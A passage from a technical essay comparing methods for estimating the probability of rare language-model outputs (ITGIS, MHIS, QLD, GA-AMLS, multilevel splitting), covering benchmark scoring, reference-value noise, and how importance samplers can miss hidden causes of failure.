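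Tuning the temperature on outputs more common than the test targets is sensible, since a real tester could measure the probabilities of those outputs directly. In the two-level example, however, the best temperature would fall by 43% from the middle of the tuning range, 10⁻⁴, to the middle of the test range, 10⁻⁷, if the difference in logit stayed the same. Real logits may not follow that example, but the tuned temperatures may well be too high for the rarest targets.

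### What "better than naive sampling" means

ARC reports that all its methods outperform naive sampling. It uses the constant as a stand-in for naive sampling because 65,536 random draws nearly always give an estimate of 0, which the fitted correction turns into the same number b.

The loss of the best constant has a simple formula. The loss is lowest when the constant equals the average true probability, and then

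loss of the constant = ln(average of μ) − average of ln μ

If the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, this gives 2.39, close to the benchmark's 2.49 to 2.62. The baseline therefore measures how widely the true probabilities are spread, and computing it requires no model calls.

Naive sampling would do slightly better than the constant. With 65,536 draws and the same even spread, about 6% of the targets would get at least one hit, almost all of them near the common end of the range. A correction that gives one value to targets with a hit and another to those without reduces the loss from 2.39 to about 2.24. The constant is thus a slightly weak baseline, but ITGIS and MHIS still perform clearly better for a single target with this many draws.

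Sharing draws between targets changes the comparison much more. ITGIS and MHIS need a separate run for each of the 256 tokens, but naive sampling can use the same draws for all of them, because each draw shows which token the model outputs. The combined budget for the 256 targets is 2²⁴ draws, or about 17 million, which gives each target about 168 expected hits at a probability of 10⁻⁵, 17 at 10⁻⁶ and 1.7 at 10⁻⁷.

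With the same even spread of probabilities and the same correction, these shared draws would give naive sampling a loss of about 0.4, far below the average for either gradient method. Pooling just ten budgets would reduce the loss to about 1.5, roughly the same as for ITGIS and MHIS. The benchmark has more rare targets than an even spread would, which would raise these figures somewhat, but with 256 targets naive sampling would still have the lower loss.

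The two samplers could still be useful to a tester concerned about one particular output, who has no other targets to share draws with. If that output had a probability of 10⁻¹², even 17 million draws would almost certainly not produce it. The benchmark, however, contains many targets and no probabilities that low. Its results support the claim that gradients help with one token at a time, but don't show whether they are the most compute-efficient way to survey a whole vocabulary.

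The budget also leaves out part of the gradient methods' cost:

- ITGIS makes 2¹⁶ forward passes and as many backward passes. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about three times that of naive sampling.
- Counting burn-in, MHIS draws 1.5 × 2¹⁶ inputs. With backward passes, its cost is about 4.5 times that of naive sampling.
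- The search for a temperature requires runs on other targets, which do not count towards the budget of any estimate.

Parulekar and Liu timed the methods on the 2-layer model. One estimate took 72 seconds with ITGIS, 132 seconds with MHIS and 1.33 seconds with QLD, whose time excludes collecting activations because all targets share them. At these speeds, covering 256 targets for one distribution would take about 5 hours with ITGIS and over 9 hours with MHIS. They count three times as many arithmetic operations for MHIS as for ITGIS, but the ITGIS count excludes backward passes. The MHIS count appears to exclude burn-in, since 2¹⁶ forward and backward passes would account for the factor of three.

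### How reliable the reference values are

The reference probabilities are themselves naive estimates. For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, 2³² draws give only about 4.3 expected hits, which explains the 48% relative error. According to Parulekar and Liu, 480 of the 2,048 targets for the 1-layer model have reference values based on 5 to 19 hits, and the shares for the other two models are slightly smaller.

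Requiring at least five hits for a token to enter the benchmark adds a small bias. Because of sampling noise, the benchmark includes some tokens with true probabilities just below 10⁻⁹ and excludes some just above it. Near this lower limit, the reference values are therefore too high on average, and an accurate method will seem to underestimate.

Neither problem explains the losses of ITGIS and MHIS. If a method returned the exact probability for a target with about four expected hits, noise in the reference value would add only about 0.1 to its loss. For a target with probability 10⁻⁸, it would add about 0.01. The noise matters more when comparing methods with similar scores, and in comparisons that give extra weight to the rarest targets.

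### Scoring without the fit

Parulekar and Liu reran ITGIS and MHIS on the same models and distributions in 2026, along with QLD and a sampler of their own. They used the temperatures from the original benchmark but scored the raw estimates. For this they needed a loss that stays finite at 0, which they call the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true probability μ and an estimate e, it is

loss = μ^(α−2) · ∫ (t − μ) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to e

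The integral adds up a penalty between the true value and the estimate. The penalty grows with distance from the true value, and the factor (t + ε)^(−α) makes it larger near zero. The small number ε keeps this factor finite at t = 0. The factor in front of the integral puts rare and common targets on roughly the same scale, and an optional extra factor can give rarer targets more weight.

With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an error by a factor of m costs the same in either direction:

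loss = 2√m + 2/√m − 4

A tenfold error gives a loss of 3.0 and a thousandfold error gives a loss of 59. Values of α above 1.5 penalize underestimates more than overestimates. As with the older loss, a method minimizes its expected loss by reporting its best estimate, and the true probabilities are used only to score the estimates, not to adjust them.

The treatment of zeros is less neutral than the treatment of other errors. With the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu chose, the formula gives these costs for an estimate of 0:

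| True probability | Cost of a zero at α = 1.5 | Cost of a zero at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 330 | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 | 30 million |

At α = 1.5, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion output incurs the same loss as an estimate about 290 times too high. For an output at the common end of the range, the loss from a zero is over a hundred times larger. This is defensible because a missed failure at 10⁻⁵ would occur far more often in use than one at 10⁻⁹, but a few zeros among the more common targets can dominate an average. Parulekar and Liu also varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as it grew, so the size of these losses depends partly on the choice of ε.

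At α = 1.5, the average losses were:

| Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 |

The two importance samplers rank much as before. ITGIS is ahead on the 1-layer model, the two are close on the 2-layer model, and MHIS is ahead on the 4-layer model. MHIS had the lower loss on two of the eight distributions for the 1-layer model, two for the 2-layer model and six for the 4-layer model. The fitted correction therefore did not cause MHIS to overtake ITGIS as depth increased.

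However, both importance samplers lose to QLD by a wide margin in the new averages, whereas they beat it in the original benchmark. ITGIS beats QLD on two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution (icl with 1 and 2 layers), and MHIS never beats it. The gap grows at α = 2, where the average losses on the 4-layer model are about 540,000 for ITGIS, 280,000 for MHIS and 860 for QLD.

Apart from the change of loss, the correction was removed, which exposed zero estimates from ITGIS and MHIS that b had hidden. QLD avoids these zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD perform worse than it should have. The new results do not show that QLD is accurate. Its errors are mostly overestimates, and a method would average about 50 at α = 1.5 if each of its estimates were off by a factor of about 700. The correction can largely remove an overestimate that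 is similar for all targets, but it can't separate one zero from another. This explains much of why the ranking of the methods depends on whether the scorer uses the correction.

The losses by distribution are consistent with the earlier signs of trouble. On every model, ITGIS had its highest loss on hex, where tuning had pushed its temperature to the limit. That loss was 539 with 1 layer, 1,141 with 2 and 1,520 with 4. On icl, the loss of ITGIS was 38 with 1 layer, 26 with 2 and 940 with 4, while that of MHIS fell from 219 to 97 to 39. If interactions between tokens cause the jump in ITGIS's loss on icl between 2 and 4 layers, they don't grow steadily with depth.

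Parulekar and Liu plot each zero as a cross at the bottom of a graph but give no counts, so it is unclear how often each sampler returned 0. Readers can't work out the counts from the average losses, because the loss from a zero varies so much with μ and because large overestimates also add to the average at α = 1.5.

They also ran each importance sampler only once per target. For QLD and their own sampler, they repeated the estimation five times on 264 targets and found that differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. The same may not hold for ITGIS and MHIS. A sampler that finds the failure region in only some runs would return 0 in the others, and a single run per target cannot distinguish this from a failure that happens every time. More runs would help with occasional failures, but consistent failures would need a better proposal.

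### A cheaper chain and a larger model

Each step of MHIS runs the model forward and backward on the proposed input, even if the chain then rejects it. Cao and colleagues try to avoid some of this computation with delayed acceptance. Their chain first screens each proposed token with a gradient-based test that takes little compute, then runs the full model only on proposals that pass.

In the standard form of delayed acceptance, the cheap test uses an approximate ratio r₁ in place of the exact ratio r from the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The chain passes the first test with probability min(1, r₁) and the second with probability min(1, r/r₁). The two probabilities multiply to give the chance of a move, and dividing this by the chance of the reverse move gives

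r₁ · (r/r₁) = r

The chain therefore still converges to the intended distribution, as long as the approximation gives exactly 1/r₁ for the reverse move. If r₁ is 0.01, the chain rejects 99% of such proposals without running the model on them.

The quick screening test can save time only if it uses information that wasn't used to make the suggestion. MHIS chooses its new token by a linear approximation, so a test based on the same approximation would accept every suggestion. Either the suggestions must come from a simpler distribution, or the test must use a different approximation.

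Cao and colleagues tested delayed acceptance on a sample of 350 reference probabilities. It cut the running time by 16.4% on the 1-layer model and also saved time with 2 and 4 layers. If the chain's draws are otherwise equally good, a 16.4% saving allows about 20% more steps in the same time. That would reduce the relative error by about 9%, which is a small improvement when typical errors are severalfold.

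The paper reports that the two versions have comparable accuracy, as measured by mean squared error. If this error was computed on the probabilities themselves, it is a weak check. A 10% error on a probability of 10⁻⁵ gives a squared error of 10⁻¹², which is a million times the squared error from returning 0 for a probability of 10⁻⁹. The two versions could therefore differ greatly on the rarest targets without visibly changing the average. Squared error on a logarithmic scale would reveal the difference, but it would be infinite for any estimate of 0.

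GPT-2 is the only larger model on which anyone has reported results for MHIS. Its smallest version has 12 layers, three times as many as the deepest model in the benchmark. Cao and colleagues found large errors on GPT-2 with both versions of the method, and most were underestimates. They suspect that with a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the chain visits the failure region so rarely that the effective sample size is tiny.

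This result weakens the impression from the smaller models, where MHIS seemed to hold up better than ITGIS as depth increased. The underestimates are what theory predicts when a proposal produces too few of the important inputs, but other causes could produce similar errors. A temperature that is too high for GPT-2 would also leave the chain among ordinary inputs, and the tuned temperatures already differ fivefold among the three small models. GPT-2 also has a different vocabulary and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Rerunning the chains at several temperatures, with some started from inputs known to produce the target token, would help show whether the tilt was badly chosen or the chain cannot reach the failures.

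## When the proposal misses part of the failure region

A sampler that finds one cause of the output but misses another returns a positive estimate that is too low, with a small margin of error. The tester gets no warning of the problem, whereas with an estimate of 0 the tester at least knows that the sampler found nothing.

### A second cause of failure

The 20-position example had a single cause of failure, which was at least 12 helpful tokens. Now add four more positions, each of which holds a certain trigger token with probability 0.015. The model also outputs the target token whenever all four positions hold the trigger. The true probability becomes

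μ ≈ 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.015⁴ ≈ 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ + 5.06 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁷

Suppose that one, two or three triggers lower the target logit by about 1 each, and only all four together activate the mechanism that produces the target. The gradient for the trigger is then about −1 on nearly every input that ITGIS draws. At T = 0.38, the tilt cuts the trigger's probability at each position from 0.015 to 0.001.

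| Cause of failure | Probability under p | Probability under q | Expected hits in 65,536 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 12 helpful tokens | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 60% | 39,000 |
| Four triggers | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 0.000000066 |

Nearly every run produces about 39,000 failures, all of the first kind, and an estimate of about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, a little over half the true probability. The error would be much larger if the trigger had probability 0.05 instead of 0.015. The true probability would then be 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, but nearly every run would still produce an estimate of about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 110 times too low.

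### Zero coverage, poor coverage and unreached regions

If the proposal gives the triggered inputs a probability of exactly zero, the estimator is biased. Its expected value is 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ instead of the true probability, and the reported margin of error is accurate only for that wrong value. An exponential tilt is never zero mathematically, but an implementation can make it zero. For example, a programmer might keep only the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at each position to save memory. Rounding can have the same effect. In 32-bit arithmetic exp(−104) rounds to 0, so at T = 0.3, the lowest temperature that Wu and Hilton chose for ITGIS, a token that scores 32 points below the best one could get a probability of zero.

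The tilt in the table gives triggered inputs a probability of 10⁻¹², so only about one run in 15 million draws one. The estimator is still unbiased, because these rare runs overestimate by enough to offset the average underestimate in the others. On average, each triggered draw adds 15⁴/65,536, or about 0.77, to the estimate of a probability near 10⁻⁷.

Even this average of 0.77 is unrepresentative, because the importance weight also includes a factor for each of the other 20 positions. A typical triggered draw has 12 helpful tokens and adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. The average comes from much rarer draws with few helpful tokens. A draw with two would add about 47,000, which is far above any possible probability, but the estimator's expected value is correct only if such draws are counted at their full weight. Most of the missing probability lies on inputs with five or fewer helpful tokens, and the tilt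 would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ draws to produce one of these together with four triggers.

A Markov chain can miss the triggered inputs even if q covers them well. Suppose four triggers together raise the target logit by 6. The whole-input tilt that MHIS uses would then put about a quarter of its probability on triggered inputs. But MHIS changes one token at a time, so a chain has to collect three triggers, each of which lowers the logit, before it can add the fourth. With 32 chains of 3,072 steps each, at most about one run in 7,500 reaches a triggered input, even if a chain with three triggers always accepts the fourth.

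A chain that reaches the triggered inputs almost never leaves them. If one of the 32 chains spends the whole recording period there, it adds about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the estimate, a tenth of the missing amount. About eight of the 32 would have to be there to give the correct answer. Apart from errors in the normalising constant, the average over many MHIS runs is therefore also close to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. Only much longer chains would remove this bias.

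The remedy depends on which of the three situations applies. A programmer can correct a truncated proposal, and longer chains or larger moves can help MHIS, but a tester with a single run sees much the same result in all three.

### Why the diagnostics look healthy

For the ITGIS tilt, the usual checks give the following results:

| Quantity, for 65,536 draws | Computed from a typical run | Exact value |
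|---|---|---|
| Estimate of μ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Relative error | 1.1% | 230 million % |
| Effective sample size | 7,900 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The exact effective sample size is the value that the computed one would approach with unlimited draws.

As in the earlier example of the hidden input, the checks use only the weights of inputs that the run has drawn. Suppose a second model behaves identically except that the four triggers have no effect. If the same sampler runs on both models with the same random numbers, the draws, weights and hits are identical unless a triggered input comes up, which happens in one run in 15 million. Any statistic computed from them, however sophisticated, is then identical too, even though the estimate is accurate for the second model and misses almost half of the first model's failures. A test that raised an alarm for the first model would therefore almost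 always raise a false alarm for the second.

One check uses the weights of all draws, including the misses. These weights should average 1 whatever the model outputs, so a lower average shows that q undersamples part of p. The average is usually about a third, the same shortfall that distorted the harmonic-mean estimate of Z. But it is just as low for the second model, where the importance-sampling estimate is fine. Any strong tilt undersamples ordinary inputs, and a low average doesn't show whether the undersampled inputs include failures.

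Detecting the problem takes information from outside the run. If red-teamers, people who search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, find a failing input another way, the tester can compute its weight p(x)/q(x). A triggered input with two helpful tokens has a weight of about 3 × 10⁹, while few hits in an ordinary run have weights above 10⁻⁵. A gap this large would show that the proposal covers a different group of failures.

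The exact relative error in the table also shows how much variance can overstate an estimator's usual inaccuracy. This tilt has about 37 billion times the variance of naive sampling, yet its estimate is usually within a factor of two of the true value.

### Counterexamples from rare-event simulation

Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone applied importance sampling to language models. A standard way to choose a proposal is to find the most likely way for the event to happen and tilt the proposal toward it. This method comes from large deviations theory, the study of how fast small probabilities shrink as an event becomes more extreme. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave examples where it provably performs badly. In some, the variance falls more slowly than that of naive sampling as the event becomes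 rarer.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, analyse a simple example with two causes. The input x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it fails if x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is the same normal distribution centred on γ, so its weights are

w(x) = exp(−γx + γ²/2)

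For γ = 5, the weight is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and shrinks as x increases, but it is about 2 × 10¹⁶ at x = −5. Arief and colleagues prove that if the number of draws grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate is almost always close to the probability of the upper tail alone. They also prove that the mean of the squared results divided by the square of their mean, both computed from the run, stays below a bound proportional to γ. For γ = 5 and 65,536 draws, the relative error computed from the run would be about 0.9%.

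Three values of k show how much the consequences can vary:

| k | Lower cutoff | True probability | Usual estimate | Exact relative variance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −4.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | −5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10²³ |
| 1.5 | −7.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10²¹ |

With k = 0.9, the typical estimate is 13 times too low. With k = 1.5, it is almost exactly right, because the missed tail holds only about one nine-millionth of the total. The exact variance is enormous in both cases, so a large theoretical variance does not show that a missed cause matters. The error in a typical run depends on the missed cause's share of μ, which the tester does not know.

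### Dominating points in practice

Researchers in this field usually describe separate causes by dominating points. Each is roughly the most probable failing input in its own part of the failure region. For a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, a failing point accounts for the failures on the far side of the plane that passes through it at right angles to the line from the centre of the distribution. A set of dominating points is a minimal set of failing points that together account for every failure. In the two-tailed example, they are γ and −kγ.

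Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, tested what happens when a sampler misses one. Their first experiment used a two-dimensional normal input and a failure region with two dominating points. The probabilities were extremely small, for example 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, but the failure region was known, so they could calculate accurate reference values. The samplers used 30,000 draws. The results were:

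- The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution as its proposal found one of the two points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, and it mostly reported a relative error below 5%.
- The cross-entropy method with a mixture of two normal distributions performed well.
- Adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches the failure region in stages, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

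Arief and colleagues define relative error as the variance divided by the squared mean. If the 5% follows that definition, the standard deviation could be up to 22% of the mean. Even 22% is misleading when the estimate is consistently half the true value.

Their second experiment simulated an automated car following a human driver whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute, giving 15 random inputs. The true crash probability is unknown. The single-normal cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting gave stable estimates, but two samplers with more flexible proposals gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues infer that the stable estimates were too low, since even the flexible samplers could have missed causes of crashes. This is reasonable evidence but not proof. It also suggests that when several unbiased samplers disagree and each has a small estimated error, the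 highest estimate is often the most credible.

### Estimating an upper bound instead

Finding every dominating point of an unknown system is difficult, so Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on μ, which is useful for safety even if it is loose. They first build a region that is certain to contain every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of this larger region.

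The certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which says that if an input fails, any input at least as extreme in every coordinate also fails. For example, if braking hard causes a crash, braking harder would cause one too. So if a tested input is safe, every input less extreme in all coordinates is also safe. The tester can rule out all of these at once and treat everything else as a possible failure.

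Arief and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The simple version uses the ruled-out region directly, but its jagged boundary creates many dominating points. The other version trains a neural network to separate failures from safe inputs, then adjusts the threshold until the network labels as safe only inputs that the tests have ruled out. In one illustrated case from the two-dimensional experiment, the simple version produced 64 dominating points and the network version produced the correct two. Both versions gave valid upper bounds in that experiment, but the simple version's were up to 100 times looser. In the driving experiment, the simple version produced 5,644 dominating points and the network version produced 42.

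The estimate is unlikely to fall below μ by more than a chosen fraction, and the number of draws needed grows only polynomially in ln(1/μ). This guarantee holds even if the network is a poor classifier, though the bound is then loose.

The assumption is hard to apply to text because tokens have no natural order from mild to extreme. The two-cause example satisfies it if the helpful token or the trigger ranks above every other token at its position, but the tester would have to know that ranking in advance. Ruling out the entire safe region would also require testing 671,840 inputs, one for each way to have exactly 11 helpful tokens and three triggers.

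The model that outputs the target when the last two tokens match breaks the monotonicity assumption however the tokens are ranked. Suppose "dog" ranks above "cat" at the last position. Since "cat cat" fails, the more extreme "cat dog" would also have to fail, but it doesn't. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the failure region monotone, but leave this to future work.

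### Mixing proposals

If the tester knows both causes, the problem is easy to fix. Let q_A be the tilt toward helpful tokens, and let q_B raise the trigger's probability to 0.9 at each of the four positions and leave the other 20 alone. Draw each input from one or the other with equal probability, and weight it by

w(x) = p(x) / (½ · q_A(x) + ½ · q_B(x))

With 65,536 draws, the relative error is about 0.9%, and this time the figure is accurate. No hit can have a large weight, because at least one of the two proposals produces it often enough. Arief and colleagues prove the general version for continuous inputs. Under some technical conditions, if a mixture has a component for every dominating point, the number of draws it needs grows only polynomially as the event becomes rarer.

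The denominator of each importance weight must contain both proposals. Suppose the tester instead runs them separately, computes each input's weight using only the proposal that produced it, and averages the two estimates. The q_A run typically gives 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ and the q_B run 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, so their average is 5.4 × 10⁻⁸, half the true value. Both estimators and their average are unbiased, but the average is typically too low because each run usually misses the failures that the other finds.

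ITGIS averages its 256 batches in this way. If half the batches tilted toward one cause and half toward the other, the final estimate would typically be about half the correct value. Putting all 256 proposals in the denominator would solve this, and the products are easy to compute. But later proposals depend on earlier draws, so the simple proof that ITGIS is unbiased would no longer apply. The obstacle for MHIS is different, because a mixture of its tilted distributions requires the normalising constant of each one.

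Mixing the original distribution p into the proposal requires no knowledge of the causes. If 10% of the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 10, which keeps the variance below about ten times that of naive sampling. In the two-cause example, this removes the extremely large weights but doesn't make the missing failures much easier to find. Only about one run in 3,000 would draw a triggered input, and the others would still give an estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸.

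A tester also cannot include a component for every possible trigger. With m equally weighted components, each gets only 1/m of the draws, so the variance can grow in proportion to m. Even if the tester knows which four positions matter, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to fill them from a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The tester therefore needs another way to find candidates for a useful mixture. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the probability ratios, so a mixture can combine methods that find different failures. It still covers only the causes of failure that at least one of those methods can find.

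### Splitting the failure region

A tester can also divide the failure region into separate parts, estimate each with its own proposal, and add the results. In the two-cause example, one run would use q_A and count only failures without all four triggers, and the other would use q_B and count only failures with all four. If each run gets half the draws, the relative error is again about 0.9%. Each run excludes the failures that would have large weights under its proposal, and the other run counts them.

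*Estimating Large Delay Probabilities in Two Correlated Queues* (Cahen, Mandjes and Zwart, 2018) applies this idea to a problem where a single tilt is provably inefficient: estimating the probability that two related random quantities both exceed a high level u, possibly at different times. The obvious proposal pushes both upwards until the faster one reaches u, then pushes only the slower one. The importance weight then depends exponentially on the slower quantity's value at the end of the first stage, which varies from run to run.

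Their method divides the possible positions into intervals. For each interval, it runs a separate simulation with a tilt suited to that interval, and counts a hit only if the slower quantity was in that interval when the faster one reached u. This limits the weights. Cahen and colleagues prove that the method is asymptotically efficient, which means its second moment shrinks at the fastest possible exponential rate. Because there are infinitely many intervals, they leave out the extreme ones, which introduces a bias they can make as small as they like.

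In experiments by Cahen and colleagues, the partitioned method needed fewer runs when the two quantities had a strong negative correlation, but the ordinary tilt did better when the correlation was positive, despite the partitioned method's theoretical advantage. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of intervals. They expect the method to become less attractive in higher dimensions, where the number of parts increases.

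Partitioning requires a quantity that separates the causes, and a good proposal for each part. Cahen and colleagues got both by analyzing a random walk with known probabilities. A tester can divide a language model's inputs in any way, such as by the token at one position, and the sum over the parts remains correct. But if every part mixes easy failures with hidden ones, the simulation for each part can miss the same hidden failures that the original sampler missed.

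### A model that computes a hash

All these remedies require a way to find each cause. Wu and Hilton describe a limiting case where search fails, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. Changing one token changes the output unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output.

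The probability is still easy to estimate. If the output behaves like 256 fair coin flips, each value has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. With 33 tokens drawn uniformly from the full vocabulary, there are more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible inputs, or about 10⁷⁷ for each output, so the true probability should be extremely close to this estimate.

A smaller version falls within the benchmark's range. Suppose the model outputs the target token when the first 30 bits of the hash match a fixed pattern, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Naive sampling needs about a billion draws per hit, and a gradient method can do no better because inputs near a failing input are no more likely to fail. In effect, a mixture would need a separate component for every failing input. With 65,536 draws, any sampler almost certainly returns 0, while the coin-flip argument gives the right answer without finding a failing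 input.

The example shows that no method based on finding failures can work efficiently on every model. ARC sees this as a reason to develop methods that use a model's internal activations instead. Such methods replace the search with an assumption, which may also be wrong. QLD assumes that two uncorrelated parts of the activations are independent. Wu and Hilton found that giving QLD many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and by their scoring it remained worse than the importance samplers. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

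QLD might also miss the four triggers, because it fits activations from ordinary inputs, where the triggered mechanism is almost always inactive. Someone who could read that mechanism from the model's weights could calculate the probability as 0.015⁴ without drawing any samples.

Wu and Hilton offer the hash as a theoretical case and give no evidence that trained models contain anything like it. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because training also follows gradients, which would make a function whose gradients carry no useful information hard to learn. However, a model could plausibly memorise a particular phrase from its training data and respond specially to it but only weakly to partial matches. That would be much simpler than a hash and could still be very hard to find by changing one token at a time. The zero estimates on the benchmark and the low estimates on GPT-2 are consistent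 with hidden causes of this kind, but they could also have other explanations. Testing this explanation on the benchmark would require examining the failing inputs found by the 2³² reference draws and checking how much probability each proposal gives them.

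## Samplers that approach the rare event in stages or learn a proposal

ITGIS and MHIS each use a single tilted distribution to try to get from ordinary inputs to failures. Two well-established alternatives are to reach failures in stages, none of which involves a very rare event, and to learn a more flexible proposal. Researchers have tried both on language models since 2024.

Many of these methods take a single prompt and sample the model's answers at random to estimate the probability of an unusual answer to that prompt. Their results can't be compared directly with those of ITGIS and MHIS, which estimate probabilities over random inputs.

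### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let s(x) be a score that reaches a_K on failures, and choose lower levels a_1 < a_2 < … < a_K. Then

μ = Pr[s ≥ a_1] · Pr[s ≥ a_2 | s ≥ a_1] · … · Pr[s ≥ a_K | s ≥ a_(K−1)]

The sampler starts with N inputs drawn from p. It discards those that score below a_1 and copies the survivors until there are N again. A Markov chain then moves each copy, rejecting any step to a score below a_1, so that the population approaches p restricted to scores above that level. The share that survives each level estimates one factor of the product. In adaptive multilevel splitting, the sampler sets each level from the current scores so that a fixed share survives.

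In the 20-position example, the levels could be 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 12 helpful tokens. None of the nine factors is then below 0.08. If the draws at each level are independent, a product of factors f_k has

relative variance ≈ Σ_k (1 − f_k) / (f_k · N)

Dividing 65,536 draws equally among the nine levels gives a relative error of about 8.6%, compared with 1,600% for naive sampling and 0.8% for the best tilt. In practice the error from splitting is larger than 8.6%, because the copies resemble each other until the chain has moved them apart. Splitting is less accurate here than a well-chosen tilt, but it needs no temperature or importance weights, and the number of levels grows only with ln(1/μ).

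Webb, Rainforth and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), using it to estimate how often random inputs make an image model violate a safety threshold. Their chain took small random steps through the input, which is easy with pixels but impossible with tokens because tokens are discrete.

### Moving through activations

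Parulekar and Liu avoid this difficulty with Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to the model's activations, since these are continuous. The randomness is still in the input. They tested GA-AMLS on the same models and target tokens as ITGIS and MHIS.

GA-AMLS works with the 512 activations the model computes just before its output layer. It first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and transforms the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then replaces the true distribution of activations with a fitted one, called the prior, in which each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution. The Student-t resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often.

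The score is the target token's margin. At each level, the sampler keeps the highest-scoring 40% of 2,000 points and moves them for 900 steps. At that 40% rate, a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 levels. The gradient in the name is the prior's gradient, which keeps the points near plausible activations. Only the rising score threshold pushes them towards the target token. Each step runs only the model's output layer.

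The ranking depends on how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. These are the average losses on Parulekar and Liu's scale, where α = 1.5 treats errors in both directions alike and α = 2 penalises underestimates more:

| Layers | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 28 | 47 | 4,500 | 860 |

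At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS does best on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly ties with QLD on the 2-layer model. ITGIS and MHIS have far higher losses because of their zero estimates. At α = 2, QLD does best on all three models because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS's errors are still large in absolute terms. A method whose estimates were all off by a factor of about 250 would have an average loss of 28 at α = 1.5.

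GA-AMLS's lead over QLD is also concentrated among the rarest targets, whose reference values are the least certain. When Parulekar and Liu left out targets with few reference hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. But it still led on all three models among targets with 50 to 199 reference hits (probabilities between about 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸), so noise in the reference values doesn't explain the whole advantage.

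### The fitted prior

GA-AMLS estimates the probability that an activation drawn from the prior produces the target token. This equals μ only if the prior is accurate in the extreme region where activations produce that token, which ordinary inputs almost never reach. If the prior is wrong there, more computation doesn't remove the resulting error from the estimate.

Parulekar and Liu tested several priors on the 2-layer model, using 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On hex, this happened for 11 of the 12 tokens with a normal prior, 6 with a slightly heavier-tailed one, 1 with their default, and none with the heaviest tails they tried. The choice of prior made little difference on the other two distributions. Another prior, which lets several coordinates be extreme together, also gave no such estimates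 on hex, but that is only one fewer than with the default.

The chains seemed to move well. Correlations between successive scores faded after about 10 of the 900 steps, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. The prior is therefore the more likely cause of the large underestimates.

The sampler can also reach activations that no input produces. Because GA-AMLS fits its prior to ordinary inputs, it might also miss the four triggers in the two-cause example, like QLD.

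### Splitting over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) shows that splitting can also produce text prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, starts from 200 normally distributed numbers. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small helper model, where each token has a position. The token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt. The Markov chain moves through the 200 continuous numbers, and the sampler doesn't need to compute the probability of a prompt. It also needs no gradients or other internal information from the tested model.

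The open-weight models answer deterministically, so only the input is random. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also sample their answers, which adds randomness to the output. The two events, an answer of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, are properties of the whole answer.

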